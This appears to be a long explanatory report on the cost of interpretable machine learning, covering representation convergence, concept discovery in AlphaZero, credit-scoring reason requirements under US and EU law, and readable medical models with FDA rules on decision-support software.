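In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report that as vision models and language models grow, they become more alike in which items they represent as similar. A vision model given photographs and a language model given captions might both place a heron close to an egret and far from a truck. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality.

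Part of this trend came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared the original similarity scores with scores computed after shuffling the items so that they no longer matched across the two models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the results as showing that model size had inflated the original scores. After the correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with scale. Measures of whether two models pick the same nearest neighbours kept rising, although the models didn't agree on how far away those neighbours are.

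When models agree about which things are similar, that is encouraging for a concept vocabulary, since a concept like "heron" groups similar things together. But this agreement is only between models, most of which learn from photographs and text made by people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if brains share the same representation, larger and more competent models should match recordings of human brain activity more closely. Even a close match would not show what else a model might represent.

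### Whether better vision models see more like people

*Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 image networks with data on which parts of a picture people use to recognise an object. As networks became more accurate, the parts they used became less like the ones people use. But adding a training term that rewarded human-like use of the picture made networks both more human-like and more accurate, so networks didn't have to become less human-like to reach high accuracy.

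Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared models' and people's judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. A model's size made almost no difference to how well it matched people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. Both studies suggest that similarity to human vision depends more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is, but they predate the vision models of 2026, so the pattern may have changed.

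### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a cleaner test of convergence because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on its internal numbers to predict human chess concepts such as king safety. They took some concepts from the chess program Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves. The probes predicted many of the concepts. A simple formula fitted to AlphaZero's evaluations also gave the pieces roughly the values that beginners learn.

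Some of this overlap later shrank. As AlphaZero got stronger, the probes got better at predicting Stockfish's score for threats, then worse. After about 100,000 of its million training steps, probes of its later layers also got worse at predicting Stockfish's score for material (the value of the pieces on the board). This rise and fall looks like Olah's curve, but a linear probe can miss a concept that the network stores in another form, and Stockfish's formula for threats is only one version of the idea.

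In his comment on Hubinger's post, Filan noted that Go players had learned a lot from the moves of strong programs, but that he knew of no new knowledge about Go from looking inside them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to get such knowledge for chess. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for a list of weights v such that

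v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the network's internal numbers along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the same numbers along a rejected one. Among the lists that satisfy this, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most weights at zero. The result stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases. Reversing the inequality finds things that the plan avoids.

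The researchers then tested whether each candidate could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's own games didn't describe them consistently better than patterns from human games.

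### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the last stage. Each tried to find AlphaZero's move in 12 or 16 puzzles, four per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without being told the concepts' names or descriptions. After that, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
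|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were only four players and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The players may also have just learned to look for counterintuitive moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they checked for such general learning by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They didn't give the grandmasters a similar comparison lesson.

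The study is a hopeful sign that people can extend their vocabulary of concepts, but the new concepts are hard to name. Schut and colleagues could describe one only roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A concept bottleneck also needs people who can judge whether a concept is present, and the researchers tested only whether players found the right move. If only world champions can learn a concept, few people will be able to use it to inspect a model.

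The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's advantage people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that another AI could learn from examples. The 97.6% doesn't measure how much people couldn't learn either, since some of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or patterns found in only one position.

One of the puzzles suggests that AlphaZero's advantage may come from how it combines familiar concepts, rather than from concepts humans lack. AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had moved it straight away. A few moves later it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the king is weakened. Chess players know each of these ideas, but they wouldn't normally combine them like this. If much of AlphaZero's strength comes from such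 combinations, a model could keep that strength while using only human concepts, provided its final layer could combine them in complicated ways. The loss in strength would come from keeping that layer simple enough to read, and adding concepts might not recover it.

### Four backbones and three verdicts

Few studies measure the accuracy gap itself at several levels of capability. Tapli and colleagues provide some data by repeating their ImageNet100 comparison with four backbones and four vision-language models that score the concepts. For each backbone, the table covers the best scorer and SAIL, the scorer that most clearly separated relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. It gives the gap to the linear probe in percentage points and the extra errors as a percentage of the probe's errors.

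| Backbone | Linear probe | Best concept model | Gap | Extra errors | Gap, SAIL | Extra errors, SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 90.12% | 1.18 | 14% | 5.74 | 66% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 92.22% | 0.50 | 7% | 3.44 | 47% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.68% | 0.42 | 7% | 5.70 | 97% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 96.14% | 0.42 | 12% | 3.00 | 87% |

With the best scorer, the accuracy gap between the probe and the concept model shrinks by almost two thirds from the weakest backbone to the strongest. The concept model's extra errors, as a percentage of the probe's errors, show no clear trend. On ResNet-50, the probe gets 8.70% of the photographs wrong and the concept model 9.88%, or 14% more. On the Perception Encoder, they get 3.44% and 3.86% wrong, or 12% more. With SAIL, the gap falls by about half while the extra errors rise from 66% to 87%. The same experiment can therefore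 support the claim that the loss shrinks, stays level or grows, depending on the scorer and the measure used.

The accuracy gap can't exceed the concept model's error rate, so it has to shrink as models approach perfect accuracy. If a concept model always makes 12% more errors than its baseline, the gap is 1.2 points when the baseline is wrong 10% of the time and 0.12 points when it is wrong 1% of the time. If the gap instead stays at 0.5 points over the same range, the concept model goes from making 5% more errors than its baseline to making 50% more. A shrinking gap on a task where models are already almost always right is therefore weak evidence that readability is hurting performance less.

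The loss can also be expressed as how far a concept model sets a developer back. With the best scorer, every concept model in the table is more accurate than the probe on the next weaker backbone, so using concepts loses less than one step of progress. With SAIL, no concept model is more accurate than that probe. With models of many sizes, researchers could instead measure the extra computation a constrained model needs to match an unconstrained one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports a small, fixed offset between interpretable language models and ordinary ones trained at many sizes, over a thousandfold range of computation.

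The four backbones are a poor substitute for such a series because they differ in design and training data as well as strength. ImageNet100 usually has 5,000 test photographs, so a gap of 0.42 points amounts to only 21 photographs, and the small differences between the three stronger backbones could be chance. Stronger features might also make leakage easier, which would narrow the gap without making the concepts more adequate.

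### Why existing tasks can't settle the question

Testing more backbones wouldn't show whether Olah or Wentworth is right. People chose ImageNet's categories and decided which photographs belong in them, so human concepts are enough for the task almost by definition. The same is true of knee grades, which radiologists assign from features they can name, and of the school mathematics that Kirchner and colleagues used to test verifiers of different sizes.

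Both sides expect the loss to be small on such tasks. Olah's curve predicts a rise only once a system relies on something people don't have, and a test scored against human answers can't reward that. If a network detected early arthritis in an x-ray that radiologists had graded as healthy, the test would count its answer as an error, while counting the answer of a constrained network that also missed the disease as correct.

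### A test that could tell the predictions apart

A better test needs a task where machines clearly outperform people and the correct answer doesn't depend on human judgement. Chess meets both conditions. It also has a large ready-made vocabulary, because programs can calculate the value of many named concepts for any position.

Researchers would train networks of several sizes, with playing strength ranging from a club player's to far beyond any world champion's. At each size, one network would rate positions without any constraint, and another would rate them using only scores for named concepts. A third would learn to predict the same concepts but would not have to use them in its ratings, like the multitask model in Koh and colleagues' experiments. All three would have the same training positions and total computation. Each would choose the move that leads to the position it rates highest,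 without searching further ahead, because a deeper search could make up for inaccurate ratings.

The networks could then play each other for Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of about 64%, whether the players are beginners or champions. So unlike a gap in accuracy, a gap in Elo wouldn't automatically shrink as the networks improved. Very strong players draw often, though, so the researchers would need many games to detect a small difference.

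They would also have to check for leakage at every size, because a larger network can probably fit more extra information into its scores. If leakage grew with size, the measured loss could stay flat while the named concepts accounted for less and less of the play. In chess, they could compare the bottleneck network with one trained only on the true concept values, as Saralajew and colleagues did for birds. They could also try both a simple and a flexible final layer, to separate the effect of missing concepts from the effect of a final layer that can't combine them.

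To take an invented example, the concept network might trail by 50 Elo points at both club and grandmaster level, but by 300 well beyond human strength. Olah's curve predicts a late increase like this. If the gap stayed at 50 points throughout, that would favour convergence.

If the increase appeared, the researchers could extract new concepts from the unconstrained network, as Schut and colleagues did, and keep those that players could learn to recognise in new positions. They would then add these concepts to the vocabulary and retrain the largest concept network. If a few dozen new concepts reduced the deficit from 300 points to 50, greater capability would mainly mean that people have to spend more time learning. If the deficit stayed near 300 even with a flexible final layer, the strongest networks would be using something that this method of extending the vocabulary can't capture.

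Chess has fixed rules and complete information, so a result from chess might not hold elsewhere. Weather forecasting would be a useful second case, because the next day's weather shows which forecast was right. The leakage checks would be harder there, since nobody can calculate the true value of every concept a forecaster uses.

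## Credit scoring, where lenders must give reasons

Repayment is an objective outcome, so lenders can measure what they lose by using a readable model. American lenders have also had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, so lending is one of the few industries where such a law has had decades to affect the choice of model.

### What a refusal letter must contain

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Writing that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

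The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Both "length of residence" and "age of automobile" are acceptable reasons, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

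The reason a lender gives must also be accurate. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a good income because it couldn't tell whether the income would continue. The journal advises against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, since her current income was sufficient, and suggests wording about the continuation or stability of income.

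### Reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 200 points and refuses an applicant who has 150.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just above the pass mark | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 40 | 50 | 72 |
| Share of credit limit used | 30 | 52 | 58 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 53 | 55 |
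| Recent applications | 45 | 50 | 52 |
| Total | 150 | 205 | 237 |

The CFPB's commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below people who only just passed, which here are the share of credit used (22 points short) and length of history (18). Or it can compare her with all applicants, which gives late payments (32) and the share of credit used (28). The lender then turns the chosen factors into standard phrases, known as reason codes.

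If the letter lists only two reasons, whether it mentions her late payments depends on the choice of method. So even a completely readable model doesn't determine the explanation. The lender could avoid the problem here by listing three reasons, and the commentary discourages only lists of more than four.

### Reasons from boosted trees

A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. One tree may use several factors, so late payments might matter more for a borrower who is also close to her credit limit. The lender therefore has no table of points to read the reasons from.

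Lenders can calculate reasons afterwards with a tool such as SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It starts from the model's average prediction for a reference group, switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. If v(S) is the average prediction when the factors in S have the applicant's values, the contribution of factor i is

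φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S contains the factors that come before i.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for the reference group, 14% with the applicant's late payments alone, 12% with her high card use alone, and 30% with both. Late payments add 4 points if they are counted first and 18 if they are counted second, so their average contribution is 11. High card use adds 2 or 16 points, which averages to 9. The two contributions add up to the 20-point difference between her and the reference group, and the lender would list late payments first because they contribute more.

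On a scorecard, with all applicants as the reference group, this calculation gives exactly the shortfalls of the second official method. The commentary also accepts other methods whose results are substantially similar, so a lender has a reasonable case for using SHAP. The case is weaker when factors interact, because there are then no separate points to compare with. The contributions don't tell the applicant what would help. If she reduced her card use to the reference level, her predicted risk would fall from 30% to 14%, a drop of 16 points rather than 9. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) counts such descriptions as informative but incomplete.

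### The FICO challenge

FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, ran a public competition in explainable machine learning in 2018. It supplied about 10,000 applications for credit secured on the applicant's home, each with 23 inputs from credit records. Entrants had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and about half of the applicants did.

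*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry from a team that included Rudin and was based largely at Duke University. The team sorted the inputs into ten groups, such as delinquency, built a small scorecard for each, and added a layer that combines the ten resulting risks into one. They compared this model with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, and with a rule-based method that IBM had entered. AUC, the second measure in the table, is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so guessing scores 0.5.

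| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| One large scorecard | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost, with Duke's intervals as inputs | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, original inputs | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| IBM's method | 71.1% | 0.621 |

Accuracy varied by about two points between test sets, so the first three models are effectively level. The readable model's 2.9-point lead over XGBoost on the original inputs is less reliable. Boosted trees choose their own cut-offs and shouldn't need predefined intervals, so that version may have been poorly tuned. But *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes IBM's entry, puts the best accuracy of any model at around 74%, so the Duke model was close to the limit for this data.

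IBM's entry had two rules with three conditions each and was 72% accurate by IBM's own measurement. It won first place in an evaluation where data scientists saw the explanations and predicted the model's output. A model this short could be worse for a lender than the two-point loss in accuracy suggests, because yes/no rules can't rank applicants for pricing or for a stricter cut-off. Duke's AUC figure for the method is probably too low and so exaggerates this weakness. When half of the applicants default, a yes/no rule that is right 71% of the time should have an AUC of about 0.71.

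Duke's original paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), observes that most algorithms perform almost equally well on data of this type, which is where Rudin's Rashomon-set argument works best. The data also helped because one of the 23 inputs, an "external risk estimate", already combines several risk markers into a single number. The Duke model shows exactly how many points that number adds, but not how someone else calculated it, so part of the prediction remains hidden.

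### Making risk move in one direction

An unconstrained model might predict a higher risk for someone with a longer credit history, and the lender would then have to list a long history as a reason in the refusal letter. Lenders can prevent this with a monotonicity constraint, which forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises.

In the Duke model, an external risk estimate below 81 adds 0.768 points of risk. The model adds a further 0.595 if the estimate is below 76, 0.748 if it is below 71, and 0.782 if it is below 64. None of these amounts may be negative, so a lower estimate can never reduce the risk. Boosted-tree programs do the same by restricting how the trees split and what values they output.

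*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) trained boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints, using three programs on five public datasets. The table gives the average drop in AUC as a percentage of the unconstrained model's AUC, and the increase in the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities).

| Dataset | Training examples | Inputs constrained | AUC loss | Brier increase |
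|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Koklev concludes that the constraints barely reduce performance on large datasets. But the two largest datasets also have the fewest inputs, so the results don't show how much performance a big lender with hundreds of inputs would lose. Reporting losses as percentages of AUC also makes them look small, because guessing already scores 0.5. If the AUC falls by 2.4% from 0.80, the model loses about 6% of its advantage over guessing. The Brier score for the Polish companies matters more than AUC to a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities.

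A constrained boosted-tree model is still a sum of many trees, and nobody can read it. These figures measure the predictive performance lost by ruling out reasons that would sound absurd, and ruling those out is only a small part of making the model readable.

### When requiring simple models is worse

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess compare two policies for a regulator whose aims differ from the lender's. The regulator can restrict the lender to simple models, or it can allow any model and impose conditions on a simple description of it. In their paper, this description is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen inputs.

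Let f be the prediction rule the lender wants, f* the one the regulator wants, and x the inputs in the description. When the two parties disagree about the right predictions, the regulator does better with the second policy exactly when

min_β E[(f − f* − x·β)²] < min_β E[(f* − x·β)²]

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the description misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's preferred rule that a simple model can't represent. The simple model may use different inputs from the description. If five inputs capture most of the disagreement but can't predict default well, banning complex models hurts both the lender and the regulator. If the disagreement is large and hard to describe, the ban can be better for the regulator.

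Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables. The lender wanted accurate predictions, and the regulator also wanted similar scores for minority and other applicants. One description used the five inputs that best explained repayment, and the other used the five most closely related to minority status. The last column gives the difference in approval rates between the groups.

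| Policy | Mean squared error | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction (boosted trees) | 0.0934 | 4.55 points |
| Five-variable linear model | 0.1103 | 1.79 points |
| Boosted trees, general description | 0.1025 | 0.87 points |
| Boosted trees, targeted description | 0.1031 | 0.04 points |

The simple model's error is 18% higher than the unrestricted model's, and its approval gap is wider than the gap under either description. This is good evidence against limiting lenders to five variables, but much weaker evidence against readable models in general, because the experiment didn't include anything like the Duke model on all 518 variables. The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the true distribution of the data and can hold the lender to its chosen description. A refusal letter doesn't give a regulator that control, because it describes only one decision.

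### The law in late 2026

The CFPB had applied the duty to give reasons to machine learning in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it stated that a lender can't use its algorithm's complexity as an excuse for not giving reasons. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the explanations' accuracy. In Circular 2023-03, it told lenders not to pick the closest item on a sample form when the real reason isn't listed.

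The bureau withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the bureau withdrew 67 documents at once without disputing the content of any of them. Regulation B and its commentary still require specific and accurate reasons, but lenders have lost the bureau's explicit warning about approximate explanations, which was the part of the guidance most relevant to tools like SHAP.

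The bureau also revised Regulation B in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. One change removes liability for neutral practices that harm a protected group, which was the regulator's concern in Blattner and colleagues' example. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit against the rule was still going ahead in August.

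European law comes closer to requiring an explanation that an applicant could use. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on its score, so the agency can't leave the legal duties to the lender. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), the court held that a person is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula isn't enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. For the applicant with high card use, that would mean telling her about the 16-point fall in risk rather than the 9-point contribution.

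The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, lets consumers ask for human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender assesses them automatically. The EU's AI Act classes consumer credit scoring as high-risk and requires, among other things, documentation, human oversight and enough transparency for the lender to interpret the output. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027. None of these laws requires a model that people can read from start to finish.

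### Whether lenders still pay for readable models

Most lenders keep their models secret, so it is hard to establish what they use. Chen and colleagues write that banks have traditionally built scorecards by hand, and that lending differs from other banking tasks because of the demand for transparency. Banks can choose methods more freely for marketing and trading, where they don't have to give reasons. The credit bureau Equifax and the bank Wells Fargo have also developed models designed to be explainable. This evidence suggests that the duty to give reasons has influenced how lenders build models, but it comes from researchers who favour readable models, not from a survey of lenders.

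A model's owner may be able to explain it even when nobody else can see how it works. FICO publishes the weights of its five categories, such as 35% for payment history, but keeps the calculation proprietary. Chen and colleagues describe how one person might be praised for using little credit and also warned about having too few accounts. Both messages might be accurate, but she can't tell whether opening another account would help. In their 2018 paper, the Duke team noted that FICO's challenge didn't necessarily ask for a readable model, and doubted that FICO would want to release one.

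Some lenders have moved further from readable decisions. Blattner and colleagues report that some credit card providers already used algorithmic underwriting. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes AI tools that score and rate corporate borrowers, often without the bank having formally added them to its credit policy or list of models. The article raises the problem of who is accountable for "a rating no one can reconstruct". Because it covers corporate loans, it shows little about how lenders treat consumers.

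The duty to give reasons has probably kept lenders to inputs they can name, and it gives them a motive to make predicted risk move in a sensible direction as each input changes. Boosted trees with SHAP can satisfy both requirements. The continued use of scorecards is little evidence of how much accuracy lenders would give up for a readable model, because on data like FICO's they give up almost none. Lenders with hundreds of inputs per applicant are a harder test, since they may lose more accuracy with a readable model, and US law already lets them keep an opaque one as long as the reasons they send out are accurate.

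## Medicine, where accuracy and explanation compete

On FICO's data, a lender loses almost no accuracy by using a readable model. Researchers studying pneumonia in the US in the mid-1990s expected to lose more but still chose a readable model.

### The asthma rule

The goal of the pneumonia project was to estimate each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUC (the ranking measure from the FICO comparison) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, their lead was about 0.02.

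The project also tried a method that learns readable rules, and one rule it learned was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive.

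The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. The networks might, for instance, have learned a similar pattern for pregnant women, who might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

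Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets twenty years later with a model called a GA2M. It adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk score:

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve a doctor can look at, such as risk plotted against age, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured grid for a pair of inputs. The model had 46 curves and 10 grids, and was trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352. The method was also tried on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 inputs per patient.

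| AUC | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model lost essentially no accuracy on either task. The table doesn't include a neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would have put the 1990s networks at about 0.86 on the pneumonia data, level with the GA2M. Both datasets are tables with meaningful columns, where Rudin's argument that readable models needn't be less accurate is strongest. The model for the second task is less readable because it has more than 4,000 terms. Nobody will read them all, so Caruana and colleagues show only the six that add most to each of three patients' risk.

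The GA2M also learned the asthma pattern and two others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower risk, probably for the same reason. A later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says the 1990s network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, which would justify the researchers' worry about what else it contained.

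### When higher accuracy is worse

The asthma case also shows a problem with using the accuracy gap to measure what is lost by making a model readable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die if sent home. A model that predicts 5% does well on the test set because it matches the records. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs the 20% figure, but a model corrected to predict it would do worse on the test set.

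Caruana (2022) makes the same point in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adding that the unrepaired model would work well for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care. Some of the accuracy that a readable model loses may therefore be accuracy that a hospital shouldn't want, and a held-out test set from the same records can't show how much.

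Reading the model has limits too. Doctors noticed the asthma term because they already knew asthma is dangerous. The age curve has a small jump at 86, and Caruana and colleagues couldn't tell whether it arises because doctors treat patients over 85 differently or is an artefact. Repairs are also partly guesswork, since the records don't show how many asthmatic patients would have died at home. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not remove the pattern, because wheezing, another of the 46 inputs, could carry part of it.

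### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

Images are a harder test than tables because they don't come with ready-made columns. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently a specialist should see the patient.

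One network turns the scan into a map that labels each point with one of 15 classes, covering normal tissue, signs of disease and flaws in the image. A second network takes only these maps as input and classifies each as urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation. The researchers trained the mapping network on 877 scans, each with about three of its 128 slices labelled by hand. They then used it to make maps of 14,884 scans and trained the second network on those maps.

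The system chose the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 new patients, judged against later clinical records. The two best of eight experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw only the scan, and the system did significantly better than the other six. Five of the eight came close to the system's accuracy once they also had a photograph of the eye and the patient's notes.

De Fauw and colleagues trained another network to go straight from scan to referral, which is a more useful comparison for judging how much accuracy the map loses. Its error rate was also 5.5%. With 997 patients, the comparison could have missed a difference of a point or so in either direction. The map-based system had also learned from the hand-labelled slices, which may have offset some loss of accuracy, as the extra labels seem to have done in Koh and colleagues' knee models. Still, this is a very good result for a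 readable intermediate step on a real clinical task.

The map let De Fauw and colleagues adapt the system to the hospital's other type of scanner without new referral labels. The original system got 46.6% of referrals wrong on that scanner's images. After they labelled slices from 152 of the new scans and retrained only the mapping network, the error rate fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients).

Clinicians can check only part of the system's reasoning. They can see whether the map shows fluid in the right place, but an ordinary deep network then turns the map into a referral. A map with a label at every point also gives that network far more detail than ten concept scores would. But nobody trained the mapping network to improve referrals, so its training didn't reward hiding extra information in the map, as joint training does in concept models. De Fauw and colleagues accept that the approach may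 fail when a diagnosis depends on something the map leaves out.

Results on skin lesions were less favourable: the concept model that De Santis and colleagues published in 2026 made about a third more errors than the ordinary network. It used about five concepts per decision, which a language model had named and labelled. The retinal system had a detailed vocabulary from specialists and no limit on how much of the map it used. These differences probably matter more than the switch from retinas to skin, although no study has varied them one at a time on the same medical images.

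### The exemption for advice that clinicians can check

American law gives developers of some medical software a reason to make it reviewable. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, so its developers don't need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

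1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

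The agency's nonbinding guidance explains how it interprets these conditions. In the 2022 version, it interpreted the third narrowly, requiring software to offer options rather than a specific diagnosis or treatment. A risk score for a particular disease counted as specific, so the pneumonia model would probably have remained a device even though doctors could read and repair it.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on January 6, 2026, and replaced that revision with another version on January 29. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January 6 version, concludes that most of the earlier policy survived. The main relaxation is that the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate,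 though it still regards this software as a device. The guidance doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. Software for urgent decisions still counts as a device, now because a clinician wouldn't have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, the data behind it, and the results of clinical studies. This is looser than the readable model that the condition seems to require. In its 2022 text, the FDA asked for a summary of the "logic or methods", while in the new one it asks for the "general approach", which could include them. Both texts give machine learning as an example of what a developer might put in this summary. The FDA also wants the clinician to see relevant facts about the patient and any missing inputs, and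 says it helps to show how the logic applied to that patient.

One example in the guidance is software that suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a published guideline. A clinician can check that match line by line. It is much less clear how a model that learned its own patterns from records would qualify. Covington points out that the guidance doesn't explain how AI products could meet the conditions or address proprietary algorithms or novel data sources.

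### What the FDA asks of AI devices

Software that analyses images can never use the exemption. The retinal system would count as a device no matter how clearly its map showed the tissue, and so would a knee model that reported every bone spur.

Such products need one of three kinds of authorisation, which an FDA bulletin lists as 510(k) clearance, a De Novo request and premarket approval. For 510(k) clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval, the most demanding, is for high-risk ones. In a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency says its review covers safety, effectiveness and whether the studies included suitably diverse patients, but it doesn't mention whether the model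 is readable.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a vendor that tracks it. Of the 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025, 1,104 were in radiology. The list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI terms. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that none of the devices uses generative AI.

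Therefore, these devices didn't generally have to be readable, and not all of them were shown to benefit patients either. Most AI devices enter the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which often doesn't require a clinical trial, so a maker can show that its device is equivalent to an older product instead of showing directly that patients do better.

### Whether doctors need to know why

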